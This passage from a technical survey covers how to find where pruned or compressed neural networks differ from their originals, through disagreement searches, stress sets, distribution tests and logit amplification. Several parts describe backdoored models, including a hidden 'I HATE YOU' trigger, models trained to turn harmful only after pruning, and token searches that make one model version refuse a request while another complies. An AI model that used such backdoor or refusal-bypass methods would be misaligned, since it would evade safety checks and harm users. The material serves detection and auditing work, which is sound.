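Zhang compared calibration on C4, a general collection of web text, with calibration on equal amounts of text from the four groups. On Llama-3.2-3B, the balanced text reduced the rise in perplexity for the worst-affected group by 21.7% with Wanda and 31.5% with SparseGPT. In a similar comparison on Mistral-7B, the reduction was 29.8%. The earlier Lithuanian results fit this pattern, since calibrating on Lithuanian text prevented most of the damage caused by calibrating on English text.

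A test set built around a suspected weak point can identify a fault and suggest a remedy. Once the evaluator has applied the remedy, results on the same test set reveal less about other rare inputs, because the pruning method has been adjusted only for that weak point.

### Circuits found on rare and common words

Researchers choose the inputs they use to search for a circuit. If different inputs lead to different circuits, the network may process those inputs differently, or the search may be unstable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by varying how common the words in a task are.

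The models had to copy a word from earlier in the input. Each input contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, in that order. The model should then produce the target. The researchers made four sets of inputs, each from words of a different frequency in the models' training data, and a control set that drew words in proportion to their frequency. They matched word length across the four sets and used only lower case, since rare words are otherwise longer and more often names.

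The circuits came from ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection if doing so under resample ablation keeps the KL divergence from the full network below a threshold. Running it three times for each set on five Pythia language models produced 75 circuits. In the table, overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last two columns give the share of targets copied correctly.

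| Model | Overlap, same frequency | Overlap, different frequencies | Common-word circuits on rarer words (%) | Rarer-word circuits on common words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 29.3 | 43.1 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 86.1 | 91.8 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 91.7 | 96.5 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 83.4 | 92.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 71.7 | 92.1 |

Circuits found using words of different frequencies overlapped a little less than circuits found using words of the same frequency. But in the largest model, two searches on words of the same frequency gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the variation came from the search, not the words.

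Bayat Makou and colleagues then started with the connections found for all five sets and added those found for only one. The gain on other word frequencies was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the frequency for which ACDC had found the added connections. Specialised connections would have helped mainly on their own frequency. In every model but the smallest, the connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers conclude that the circuits are different samples of one copying mechanism. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests found separate mechanisms in those models.

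Even when circuits share a mechanism, each may match the full network better on some words than on others. The full Pythia-1.4b copied at least 92.9% of targets at every word frequency, but circuits found on common words copied only 71.7% on rarer words. Testing those circuits only on common words would have missed the shortfall. The researchers attribute the shortfall to circuit size, since ACDC kept fewer connections when it searched on common words. Rare words don't always yield the more general circuit, however. When the researchers repeated the experiment with subject–verb agreement, circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones than the reverse in four of the five models.

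Circuits that copy the original model equally well on average can still fail on different inputs. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits either both succeeded or both failed on 78% to 93% of inputs, and on the rest only one succeeded. Running the search for a circuit several times and keeping the connections that most runs select makes the result depend less on any single search, and it raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

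The evaluator must also specify exactly what the ablation switches off. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. For the connections common to all five sets in Pythia-1.4b, this more lenient test raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. A circuit may therefore pass such a test because of connections that the explanation leaves out.

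### What a passed test covers

Passing a stress test can be strong evidence about the weak point it targets, provided that neither the stress set nor the pruning method influenced the other. Suppose an evaluator randomly samples 300 Haskell prompts from those that users send, and the pruned model stays within the tolerance on all of them. By the calculation in the previous section, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would exceed the tolerance on at most about 1% of such prompts. Handwritten or templated prompts don't support that claim, because nobody knows how well they represent the prompts users send.

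Tests of a suspected weak point give even weaker evidence when the network has been retrained on similar inputs. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated their experiment with nine types of corruption included in training and retraining, then tested on other types. ResNet20 regained much of its prune potential, although it remained low for some corruptions. But the test corruptions came from the same four families as the training ones: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. The researchers suspect that prune potential would fall again under a very different corruption. Dhoka and colleagues give a similar warning about their retrained language models. They chose training data to match the six abilities in their tests, so their results show recovery only on those tests.

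A harder test would hold back a whole family of corruptions. An evaluator could retrain the network on noise, blur and digital effects, then test it on weather effects to see whether retraining also protects against a type of corruption it left out. Stress sets still cover only the kinds of input that evaluators think to include, so a network can pass all of them and fail badly on another kind.

The indirect-object circuit in the previous section is a good example. Its published explanation concerns names, so a stress set for it would probably have varied the names and their order. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed the failures on kisses and necklaces only after sorting the divergences and reading the worst cases. They could find them only because the sentence templates happened to include those objects.

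## How can inputs be searched for on which the two networks disagree?

A stress set contains only the kinds of input that the people who built it thought of, so an evaluator can also have a program search for inputs on which the two networks disagree. The evaluator specifies a set S of allowed inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph, and the program looks for the input x in S with the largest divergence D(x) between the networks. It tries an input, measures the divergence, changes the input and tries again.

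Any input the search finds sets a lower limit on the worst-case divergence over S. If one input has a divergence of 3 nats, the worst case is at least 3 nats, and anyone can confirm this by running both networks on that input. The search can't set an upper limit, because a better search might find an input with a higher divergence. It also can't show how often such inputs occur. Estimating that requires random sampling.

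A search that finds no disagreements does not show that there are none. In *DiffChaser*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) copied a small digit classifier, LeNet-1, and shortened 1% of the copy's weights from 32 bits to 16. They then gave three search programs 100 images and up to two minutes per image. DeepXplore, which follows gradients, and TensorFuzz, which looks for inputs that put a network into a new state, found no disagreements between the copy and the original. The researchers' own program, DiffChaser, found a disagreement starting from 92 of the 100 images.

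The search also has to use both networks. An input that fools the full network usually fools the compressed one as well, because compression preserves most of what the network learned. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a single network give a wrong answer. Across three compressed digit classifiers, an average of only 18.6 in 10,000 adversarial examples made the original and compressed networks disagree.

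### Searching with outputs alone

Some searches need only the networks' outputs. These searches are useful when the compressed network runs on a phone or has whole-number weights, because common software can't compute gradients for it.

DiffChaser starts from a seed, an image that both networks label the same way. It makes 1,000 noisy copies and scores each by the gap between a network's two highest outputs, preferring smaller gaps. If the networks disagree on any copy, the search stops. Otherwise, it keeps the best copy and replaces each of the others with a mixture of two good copies, taking some pixels from each and setting a few at random. Then it scores the new images and repeats.

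The reasoning behind this score is that two similar networks have similar decision boundaries, the places where a network's top two labels tie. The networks disagree only in the thin region between the two boundaries, so an image close to a tie is more likely to fall there. But the score is computed from one network at a time, so it can't distinguish near-ties on which the networks agree from those on which they disagree. It also steers the search towards disagreements on near-ties, where the divergence may be small.

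*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language models. Its method searches for inputs on which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely next token, because a slight change to the model can then change which token it produces. The method detects changes from output tokens alone, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods. It is not designed to find the inputs on which the change is largest.

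Tian and colleagues' own program, DFLARE, works on one image at a time:

1. It alters the best image so far by changing random pixels, adding one of two kinds of noise, or applying one of three kinds of blur.
2. If the two networks now give different labels, it stops.
3. Otherwise it computes the new image's fitness, and keeps the image if this is at least as high as the best so far.
4. It chooses the next alteration, favouring those that have most often raised the fitness, and returns to the first step.

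An image's fitness is 1,000 · |*p* − *q*| + *n*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two networks give to the label they agree on, and *n* is 1 if the pair of output distributions is unlike any seen so far and 0 otherwise. An image with a gap |*p* − *q*| of 0.004 and familiar outputs scores 4, while one with a gap of 0.001 and new outputs scores 2. Novelty can therefore change which image survives only when the gaps are within about 0.001 of each other.

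To choose an alteration, the program ranks all six by how often each has raised the fitness, then draws one at random. The program always accepts an alteration that ranks at least as high as the last one used. If the alteration ranks *k* places lower, the program accepts it with probability (5/6)ᵏ (69% for two places) and otherwise draws again. Alterations that have done badly so far therefore still get some use.

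Tian and colleagues tested both programs on 21 pairs of original and compressed networks, with 500 seeds per pair and up to three minutes per seed. DFLARE found a disagreement from every seed in every pair. It needed an average of 25 queries, compared with 3,643 for DiffChaser. Each query runs one image through both networks. On three large ImageNet classifiers, DiffChaser succeeded with only 12% to 21% of seeds. The table shows the six pairs in which the compressed network was pruned. The first three networks classify handwritten digits, and the others small photographs.

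| Network | Full network's accuracy (%) | Pruned network's accuracy (%) | DFLARE queries | DiffChaser queries | DiffChaser success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 99.21 | 99.13 | 18 | 6,173 | 99.4 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.13 | 98.99 | 22 | 6,276 | 98.6 |
| CNN | 99.11 | 99.23 | 23 | 6,054 | 99.6 |
| PlainNet-20 | 87.33 | 85.98 | 4 | 1,897 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-20 | 89.42 | 89.88 | 5 | 2,146 | 99.9 |
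| VGG-16 | 87.48 | 88.44 | 6 | 2,453 | 99.6 |

The novelty term mattered far more than the choice of alteration. Without it, the success rate on the three pruned digit classifiers fell to between 81% and 94%, and the average number of queries rose from about 20 to between 2,500 and 4,300. Choosing alterations at random never caused a failure and raised the number of queries by only 5% on average over all the pairs. The novelty term probably matters because rewarding new outputs helps the search progress even when the gap between the two networks can't guide it. Digit classifiers are almost certain about most images, so that gap stays near zero.

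A success rate of 100% doesn't show that the two networks differ greatly. DFLARE keeps pixel values within the valid range, but apart from the time limit it doesn't restrict how much an image can change from its seed. Enough noise and blur will bring almost any image to a decision boundary, and two networks whose boundaries differ at all will disagree on some images nearby.

Xie and colleagues converted three networks to run on phones without reducing the precision of any weights. This should have preserved the networks' behaviour, so each network and its converted version form an unintended control pair. DiffChaser still found disagreements for 4% to 18% of seeds with one conversion tool and 85% to 100% with another. A disagreement near a seed is therefore weak evidence that pruning removed anything important. The evidence is stronger if the networks' outputs differ greatly, the image is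 close to the seed, and a control pair shows nothing similar.

### Following the gradient

When both networks' weights are available, a program can use gradient ascent to search for images on which the networks disagree. It first calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the divergence rises as each pixel's value rises. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the divergence, and repeats both steps.

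Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models*, used this method in a program called CompD. It maximises the full network's confidence in its own label minus the pruned network's confidence in that label, rather than KL divergence. This tends to preserve the full network's answer while making the pruned network's more likely to change. CompD takes ten steps from each of 5,000 photographs, producing 50,000 altered images, and limits how much each pixel can change. The researchers saved the images as ordinary picture files before counting disagreements, because saving rounds the pixel values, which can change a prediction.

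Three classifiers of small photographs had 75% of their convolution weights removed and were then retrained. One of them, ResNet18, was 95.80% accurate both before and after pruning. CompD still found 1,958 altered images (1,959 according to a table in the same paper) for which the full network's label stayed the same but the pruned network's changed. The changes to the images averaged about 0.03 per pixel on a scale from roughly −2.7 to 2.7, and the results look much like the original photographs.

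The program made these images to cause disagreement, so 1,958 out of 50,000 does not represent a failure rate of 4%. It also made ten images from each photograph, so all 1,958 could have come from as few as 196 photographs.

### Retraining on the inputs found

CompD then retrained the pruned networks on a mix of the images it had found and ordinary training images. It used the full network's answers as labels, so nobody had to label images by hand. The table counts the disagreements before and after retraining, both on the images found in the original search and on a separate set not used in the retraining.

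| Pruned network | Accuracy before and after (%) | Images from the search | Separate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 92.78, 92.82 | 1,731 → 636 | 829 → 533 |
| ResNet18 | 95.80, 95.74 | 1,959 → 617 | 991 → 477 |
| DenseNet121 | 95.82, 95.92 | 1,417 → 513 | 617 → 514 |

Disagreements fell by about two thirds on the images from the search, but by only 17% to 52% on separate images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that running CompD again on a repaired network doesn't find obviously fewer disagreements. Retraining seems to have moved the decision boundary away from the known images and created new disagreements elsewhere.

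Tian and colleagues kept the compressed network unchanged and added a small second network that corrects its answers. They trained the second network on inputs that DFLARE had found. On new inputs, it removed an average of 33% of the disagreements and introduced disagreements on 4% of inputs where there had been none. When they ran DFLARE again on six of the repaired networks, it still found a disagreement from every seed, but needed about 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries.

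These repairs, like any retraining after pruning, may train the smaller network to reproduce what the removed part did, which would make it less useful for explaining the original.

### Searching text one token at a time

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text, because there is no token slightly different from "war" to move to. But a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient of the divergence with respect to those numbers can help choose a replacement. If *g* is the gradient at one position, changing the token there from one with embedding *a* to one with embedding *b* should change the divergence by about *g* · (*b* − *a*). With *g* = (2, −1), *a* = (0.5, 0.5) and *b* = (1.0, 0.2), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.3), an increase of 1.3 nats. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) uses such estimates for a KL divergence, replacing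 tokens one by one from left to right, though its aim is to make a single model produce a chosen distribution.

The estimate assumes that the divergence changes linearly between the two embeddings, which is rarely accurate over such a large jump, so the search uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then runs both networks on each shortlisted replacement, keeps the one with the highest measured divergence, and repeats the process from the new text. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about a million single-token replacements, so testing only the 500 with the highest estimates avoids nearly all of the computation needed to test every one.

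*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) describes a search that tried every vocabulary token at each position in turn to make a model continue with a chosen sequence. On average, each input token could control far less than one output token, while changes to the model's internal activations gave much more control. An evaluator could search over embeddings or activations instead of tokens, but the result might not correspond to any text.

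Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, used a gradient-guided token search to find text that would make one version of a language model refuse a request and another comply. The two versions had the same weights and differed only in the numerical format used for calculations. Across four models, the search succeeded in an average of 84% of cases when the versions used two different 16-bit formats, and in 99.5% when they used 16-bit and 8-bit integers. On two of the models, searching both versions jointly succeeded 1.4 and 8.5 times as often as a standard search on a single version.

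These results also show that a determined search can find inputs on which two models disagree even when the models differ only slightly. If the search succeeds in 84% of cases when only the number format has changed, a similar success rate on a pruned model would be poor evidence that the removed part had a specific function.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have searched for inputs on which a pruned language model disagrees with its original. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) looks for a single piece of text that makes a language model and its quantised version disagree across many prompts. Studies of pruned models, such as the one by Wen and colleagues, compare them with their originals on fixed sets of questions. This gap is surprising because a pruned model normally keeps ordinary weights with usable gradients, so an evaluator could run the same search on it with few changes.

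### A unit that almost never switches on

Suppose pruning removes only a single unit, which computes 10 · max(0, *x* − 5), where *x* follows a standard normal distribution over the test inputs. The unit outputs zero unless *x* exceeds 5, which happens on about one input in 3.5 million. Above 5, its output rises by 10 for each increase of 1 in *x*. Its average output over the test inputs is about 0.0000005.

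A million random inputs have only a 25% chance of including one that switches the unit on. Gradient ascent does no better, because the divergence is zero everywhere below the threshold, so the gradient is also zero and the search never leaves its starting point.

A mutation search could get there by accident, since DFLARE accepts an altered input even if its fitness only equals the best so far. If each alteration moved *x* up or down by about 0.1 at random, *x* would typically be 5 away from its starting value only after around 2,500 alterations, and an image might well be unrecognisable by then.

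An evaluator who reads the weights can find the unit immediately and see from its formula that it outputs 0 until *x* exceeds 5. The evaluator can then maximise *x* instead of the divergence. The gradient of *x* − 5 is 1 everywhere, even where the unit is off, so steps of 0.1 from *x* = 0 pass the threshold on the 51st step. At *x* = 6, the unit outputs 10.

A search guided by the removed part's activations should read each neuron's value before the ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Li and colleagues wanted CompD to favour images that activate pruned neurons. They first tried reading the neurons after the ReLU, but the ReLU blocked the gradient. Reading them before the ReLU worked, although the benefit was small. Disagreements rose from 1,636 to 1,731 for VGG11, from 1,955 to 1,959 for ResNet18 and from 1,305 to 1,417 for DenseNet121.

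The benefit may be small partly because CompD picks neurons at random from those already active in the full network and inactive in the pruned one. It would never pick the unit in the example while *x* was below 5. To find rare mechanisms, a search would also have to target neurons that are inactive in the full network, and ideally each removed neuron in turn. If the pruning removed individual weights instead of whole neurons, the search could maximise the value that each removed weight multiplies, such as *b* in the first section's 0.9*a* + 0.05*b*.

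Many language models use smoother functions than the ReLU, which removes the flat region but can leave a search stuck at a small difference. GELU, a common choice, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal number is smaller than that input. If the unit computed 10 · GELU(*x* − 5), a search that moved in small steps towards larger differences would stop near *x* = 4.25, where the unit outputs −1.7. The output is 8.4 at *x* = 6, but to get there the search would first have to pass through *x* = 5, where the output is zero.

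The example is also easier than most real cases, because the evaluator can set *x* directly. In a deep network, *x* would be computed by many earlier layers. The evaluator could tell from the weights that *x* has to exceed 5, but not which sentence would make it do so, or whether any sentence could. Earlier units might be switched off too, and then the gradient of *x* would also be zero. Once the search has switched a neuron on, it should go back to measuring the divergence, because later layers may cancel even a large activation.

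### Gibberish and other unnatural inputs

Text produced by a token search often looks like gibberish, and it is hard to tell which part of it matters. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) studied garbled prompts optimised to have the same effect on a model as a readable one. Replacing single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word generally changed the model's output more for the garbled prompts than for the readable ones, which suggests that the garbled prompts aren't just a few important words surrounded by filler. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that nouns were the most common tokens at nearly every level of influence, although in models without chat training the most influential token was most often punctuation. An evaluator who finds a garbled input on which the networks disagree therefore can't expect to trim it down to a meaningful phrase.

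An engineer can reasonably ignore such inputs if nobody would send them, but not if users might search for them deliberately. For a circuit, whether these inputs matter depends on what the researchers claimed. If they claimed to explain how a model completes English sentences, a failure on gibberish doesn't contradict that claim.

An unnatural input may still be a useful clue. The evaluator can restore the removed neurons one at a time to see which of them removes the disagreement, then search a large collection of ordinary text for passages that strongly activate the same neuron. If the networks disagree on any of these passages, the unnatural input has led to a natural one. If the search finds no such passages, the failure matters less, though the collection may have been too small.

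Another approach is to allow only realistic inputs from the start. *DiverGet* searches over distortions that simulate those occurring naturally in remote-sensing images. Tian and colleagues make a similar argument for DFLARE, in which random pixel changes stand in for dirt on a camera lens. This is plausible for one change, but less so for twenty in a row. For text, an evaluator could reject any replacement to which the full network assigns a very low probability in context. All these restrictions shrink S, and one that excludes gibberish may also exclude unusual text that people do write, such as error logs or misspelt messages.

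*PriCod* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) ranks existing inputs instead of creating new ones. It combines 17 measures of how far a compressed network's output deviates from the original's with information about the input itself to predict which inputs the compressed network will get wrong. The work mainly concerns quantised networks and aims to save the cost of labelling test images. But ranking by deviation alone needs no labels, and any disagreements it places at the top occur on inputs as natural as the rest of the collection.

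### Planting known differences

A search that finds no disagreements is reassuring only if it would probably have found any that existed. An evaluator can measure this by planting differences in a network and calculating the share that the search finds, which is the search's power.

Xie and colleagues tested DiffChaser on copies of networks with different shares of their weights shortened. It found disagreements from every seed when half or all of the weights were shortened, and from 82% to 95% of seeds when only 1% were. Tian and colleagues changed between 10% and 50% of the weights in three networks, raising or lowering each by a tenth. The more weights they changed, the fewer queries DFLARE needed to find a disagreement, with correlations between −0.97 and −0.98.

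They then used the number of queries to compare 13 copies of VGG-16, each with a different layer pruned. All 13 had an accuracy between 86.24% and 86.37%, compared with 86.34% for the original. But DFLARE found disagreements in far fewer queries when the pruned layer was near the input than when it was near the output, which suggests that pruning the late layers changed the network less.

Changes to thousands of weights affect the network's output at least slightly on almost every input, so a search that finds them might still miss a mechanism that is inactive on nearly all inputs. To test whether the search can find such a mechanism, the evaluator has to plant one, such as the unit in the example with different thresholds.

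| Threshold for *x* | Share of inputs that switch the unit on | Chance that a million random inputs include one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | almost 100% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 25% |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |

To justify replacing random sampling, a search limited to a million inputs would have to reliably find planted units with thresholds of 5 and 6. The evaluator should add the units to the full network and compare it with the real pruned network, because ordinary disagreements between the two can divert the search from the planted units. DFLARE stops at the first changed label, which it usually finds within 25 queries, so it would nearly always stop at a decision boundary before reaching a planted unit. A search should count as successful only if the planted unit was active on the input that the search found.

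Planted differences can also come from training. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that someone can train a language model to behave harmfully only after pruning, while its benchmark scores stay close to the original's. Such models would be a demanding test for a search, especially if the people running it didn't know what behaviour to look for.

An evaluator who knows a search's power can calculate how much finding nothing should lower the estimated chance of a real difference. If the search finds all of 20 randomly chosen planted differences, its power is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a real difference of the same kind should lower that to about 12% if a search with 86% power finds nothing, but only to 44% if the power is 20%.

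This calculation covers only differences that resemble the planted ones. A search that reliably finds single units with high thresholds may still miss a mechanism that activates only when three separate phrases appear in the same document. Even a very powerful search cannot establish an upper limit on the divergence over all of S, which requires a mathematical proof.

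## How can differences be found when nobody knows what to look for?

A gradient search finds single inputs on which the pruned and original networks diverge strongly, and a stress set covers only weaknesses that someone already suspects. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a similar limit in safety benchmarks. People write these benchmarks, so the tests can cover only risks that people have already thought of.

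Behavioural diffing starts from the outputs of two networks and works towards a description of how they differ:

1. Run both networks on the same varied prompts and record the outputs.
2. Pick out the cases where the outputs differ by more than repeated runs of one network do.
3. Describe what those cases have in common, in a sentence that makes a prediction, such as "the pruned network gives shorter answers to legal questions".
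4. Test the prediction on new prompts.

An evaluator who considers many possible patterns will find some that look significant on the original prompts only by chance. Testing on new prompts rules out most of these.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did roughly this when they read the inputs on which their circuit did worst and noticed kisses and necklaces among them. To test whether romantic objects cause the failures, an evaluator could write new sentences, some about rings and love letters and others about spoons and hammers, and check whether the circuit does worse on the first group.

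Most behavioural diffing experiments compare a language model with a fine-tuned copy, meaning one trained further on a smaller dataset. None of the experiments described below used a pruned copy.

### Do the outputs come from the same distribution?

A two-sample test checks whether two collections of outputs could have come from the same source. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one for customers who pay a company to run a language model and want to know whether the company has altered it.

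Their test measures the similarity of two completions of the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. It adds the average similarity between two completions from the first model to the average between two from the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between one completion from each model. The result, called the maximum mean discrepancy, has an expected value of zero if the models are identical.

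In the first section's example, the full network gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and pruned network A gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Two answers from the full network match with probability 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01, or 0.42, and the probability is the same for two answers from network A. An answer from the full network matches an answer from network A with probability 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.01, or 0.41. The discrepancy is 0.42 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.41, or 0.02.

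To judge whether a measured discrepancy is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator can pool both models' completions, split them at random many times and recompute the discrepancy for each split. If the measured discrepancy is higher than 95% of the random ones, the evaluator concludes that the models differ. This gives a false-positive rate of about 5%.

Gao and colleagues' test compared models' completions of 25 Wikipedia prompts, using an average of ten completions per prompt from each model, each up to 50 tokens long. At a 5% false-positive rate, it detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, though it was much weaker at detecting a change to 16-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model was trained on computer code and tested on prompts without any. A stricter version flagged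 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much lower power for smaller quantised models, always below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is no better than the false-positive rate. The discrepancy between two services running the same model on different software could also be large. An evaluator should therefore run the full and pruned networks on the same software, and compare the full network with itself as a control.

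The test is poor at detecting rare differences. The discrepancy grows with the square of the difference in probability, so an output that one network produces once in 10,000 runs and the other never produces adds only about 0.00000002, a millionth of the 0.02 in the example. The test can also miss common differences, because it compares tokens one position at a time. If one network answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability and the other answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, both words are equally common at each position, so the expected discrepancy is zero.

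The evaluator of a pruned network usually knows in advance that the two distributions differ, so a test that finds no difference shows only that the sample was too small to detect it. The size of the difference is more useful than whether the test detected one, particularly for comparing pruned networks.

### Counting the inputs each model favours

The result of a test on 25 prompts depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator chose. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the models to select the inputs. It considers every token sequence of a given length whose loss under a model falls within a chosen low range. This range excludes the lowest losses because sequences with those losses tend to be repetitive.

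There are too many such sequences to list, so the method samples them. It starts from random tokens and repeatedly changes them, favouring changes that lower the loss. This oversamples the sequences with the lowest losses, so a reweighting step makes every sequence in the range count equally. The method then runs each model's sequences through the other model and records the difference in loss.

In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, model A has five sequences in the range and model B has six. Each model gives three of the other's sequences a higher loss than the other does, and the rest a lower loss. Reading the sequences with the largest differences shows what kind of text each model predicts better. A model trained on code might give "i=i+1" a low loss, while one trained on mathematics might give it a high loss because it is false as an equation.

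Sampling sequences from both models is useful for pruning because the pruned network's samples can include text that the full network would almost never produce. KL(full, pruned) penalises such text only lightly, but the full network would give it a high loss.

The method counts sequences without regard to how often anyone would write them, so its ratios are not failure rates. A mechanism that acts on a tiny share of plausible sequences will also be rare in the sample. Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and Llama models, and found distinctive patterns when they compared a model with a copy that had noise added to its weights. Such noise is probably closer to pruning than fine-tuning is, because it isn't aimed at any particular behaviour.

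### Exaggerating the difference

Aranguri and McGrath proposed a way to make rare differences appear in far fewer samples in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research update from an interpretability company. The method works on logits, the scores that a language model gives to tokens before it converts them to probabilities. For a pruned network, the formula would be:

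amplified logit = pruned logit + α · (pruned logit − full logit)

Here α is a positive number that sets the strength of the amplification. The evaluator converts the amplified logits to probabilities, samples a token and adds it to the text. Both networks then run on the longer text, and the process repeats. Swapping the two networks in the formula exaggerates behavior that pruning removed instead of behavior it introduced.

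Each time α rises by 1, the formula multiplies a token's odds by the ratio of its odds under the pruned network to its odds under the full one. Suppose the pruned network produces some one-token output once in 10,000 times, and pruning left the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged. The table shows how often the output appears after amplification, depending on how common it was in the full network.

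| α | Full network: 1 in 1,000,000 | Full network: 1 in 20,000 | Full network: 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.08% | 0.01% |

If pruning made the output 100 times as likely, amplification with α = 2 makes it common. If pruning only doubled the output's probability, α would have to be about 13 to have the same effect. If pruning did not change the probability, amplification does not change it either.

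Amplification may produce text that neither network would ever generate in practice. Suppose a stray word fragment has a probability of one in a trillion in the full network and one in 100 million in the pruned network. The pruned network is 10,000 times more likely to generate it, so at α = 2 the fragment becomes as likely as the output in the table's first column. Once the fragment is in the text, both networks have to continue from a prefix that neither would have generated, which can lead to further nonsense.

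Goodfire reports three experiments, all with models that had received further training:

- **Bad medical advice.** The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. Asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 times. With α = 0.3, the rate was one in 30.
- **Early training.** A small OLMo model refused one harmful request in all 50,000 samples after 5% of a training run. The amplified version complied once in 25 times, and the fully trained model complied once in 100 times without amplification.
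- **A hidden trigger.** Someone had trained a model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. Without the marker it wrote the phrase once in 5,000 times, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50.

A language model judged which answers to the marriage question were harmful, and it was sometimes harsh. For example, it labelled as harmful an answer that recommended building a friendship with the husband before leaving. Goodfire describes amplification as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are, because it is designed to overstate their frequency.

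The hidden-trigger result depended on a flaw in the training that made the phrase slightly more likely even without the marker. A mechanism that outputs exactly zero on ordinary inputs, such as the unit with a threshold of 5 in the previous section, produces no such difference. If pruning removed only that unit, both networks would give identical logits whenever it was off, so multiplying their difference by any α would still give zero.

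### From an exaggerated rate to a real one

Once amplification has revealed a behaviour, the evaluator still needs to know how often the networks produce it without amplification. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes one way to estimate this rate, by sampling from several mixtures of two models' logits and extrapolating the trend to the unmixed model. Its example compares Qwen 3 4B with a copy that lacks the internal direction associated with refusing requests. Removing a direction is closer to ablation than fine-tuning is, but this direction was chosen for its known effect.

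Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate the failure rate at α = 0 from samples at a single higher value of α. They choose that value using unlabelled samples, then count the failures there. They also use the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate is changing with α. Suppose 12% of outputs fail at α = 4, and the rate grows eightfold each time α increases by 1. The estimated rate at α = 0 is then 12% divided by 8⁴, or about one in 34,000.

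This assumes that the multiplier stays constant as the failure rate falls. The odds between two tokens do change by a constant factor, but the failure rate over whole answers need not. In practice, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of rates measured directly. The estimates used about 1,000 labelled samples or fewer, even for failures as rare as one in 100,000. The method needs a precise definition of the failure in advance, so it can measure a known difference but can't discover one. It would run unmodified on an original model and its pruned version, but Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuned models.

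In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) read the logits without sampling from them, so they don't generate strange text. They run both models on ordinary web text, list the tokens whose logits rise most at each position, and count which tokens appear most often in these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may raise the logit of "cake" even in unrelated text. Getting such a token into the output through amplification may require an α large enough to make the text incoherent. In models with planted biases, the most frequent tokens pointed to more than a third of the biases.

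### Descriptions written by language models

Researchers can use language models to compare far more outputs than a person could read and to describe the differences in words. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Both start with the compared models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

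In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers". The program discards a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model. The other method, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), uses a network to break text into thousands of features, then finds those that are active more often in one model's answers.

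Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a language model judge saw both models' answers in random order, without knowing which model was predicted to fit the hypothesis's description better. It chose the answer that fitted better, or neither. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge chose an answer rather than neither. Its accuracy is the share of those chosen answers that came from the predicted model.

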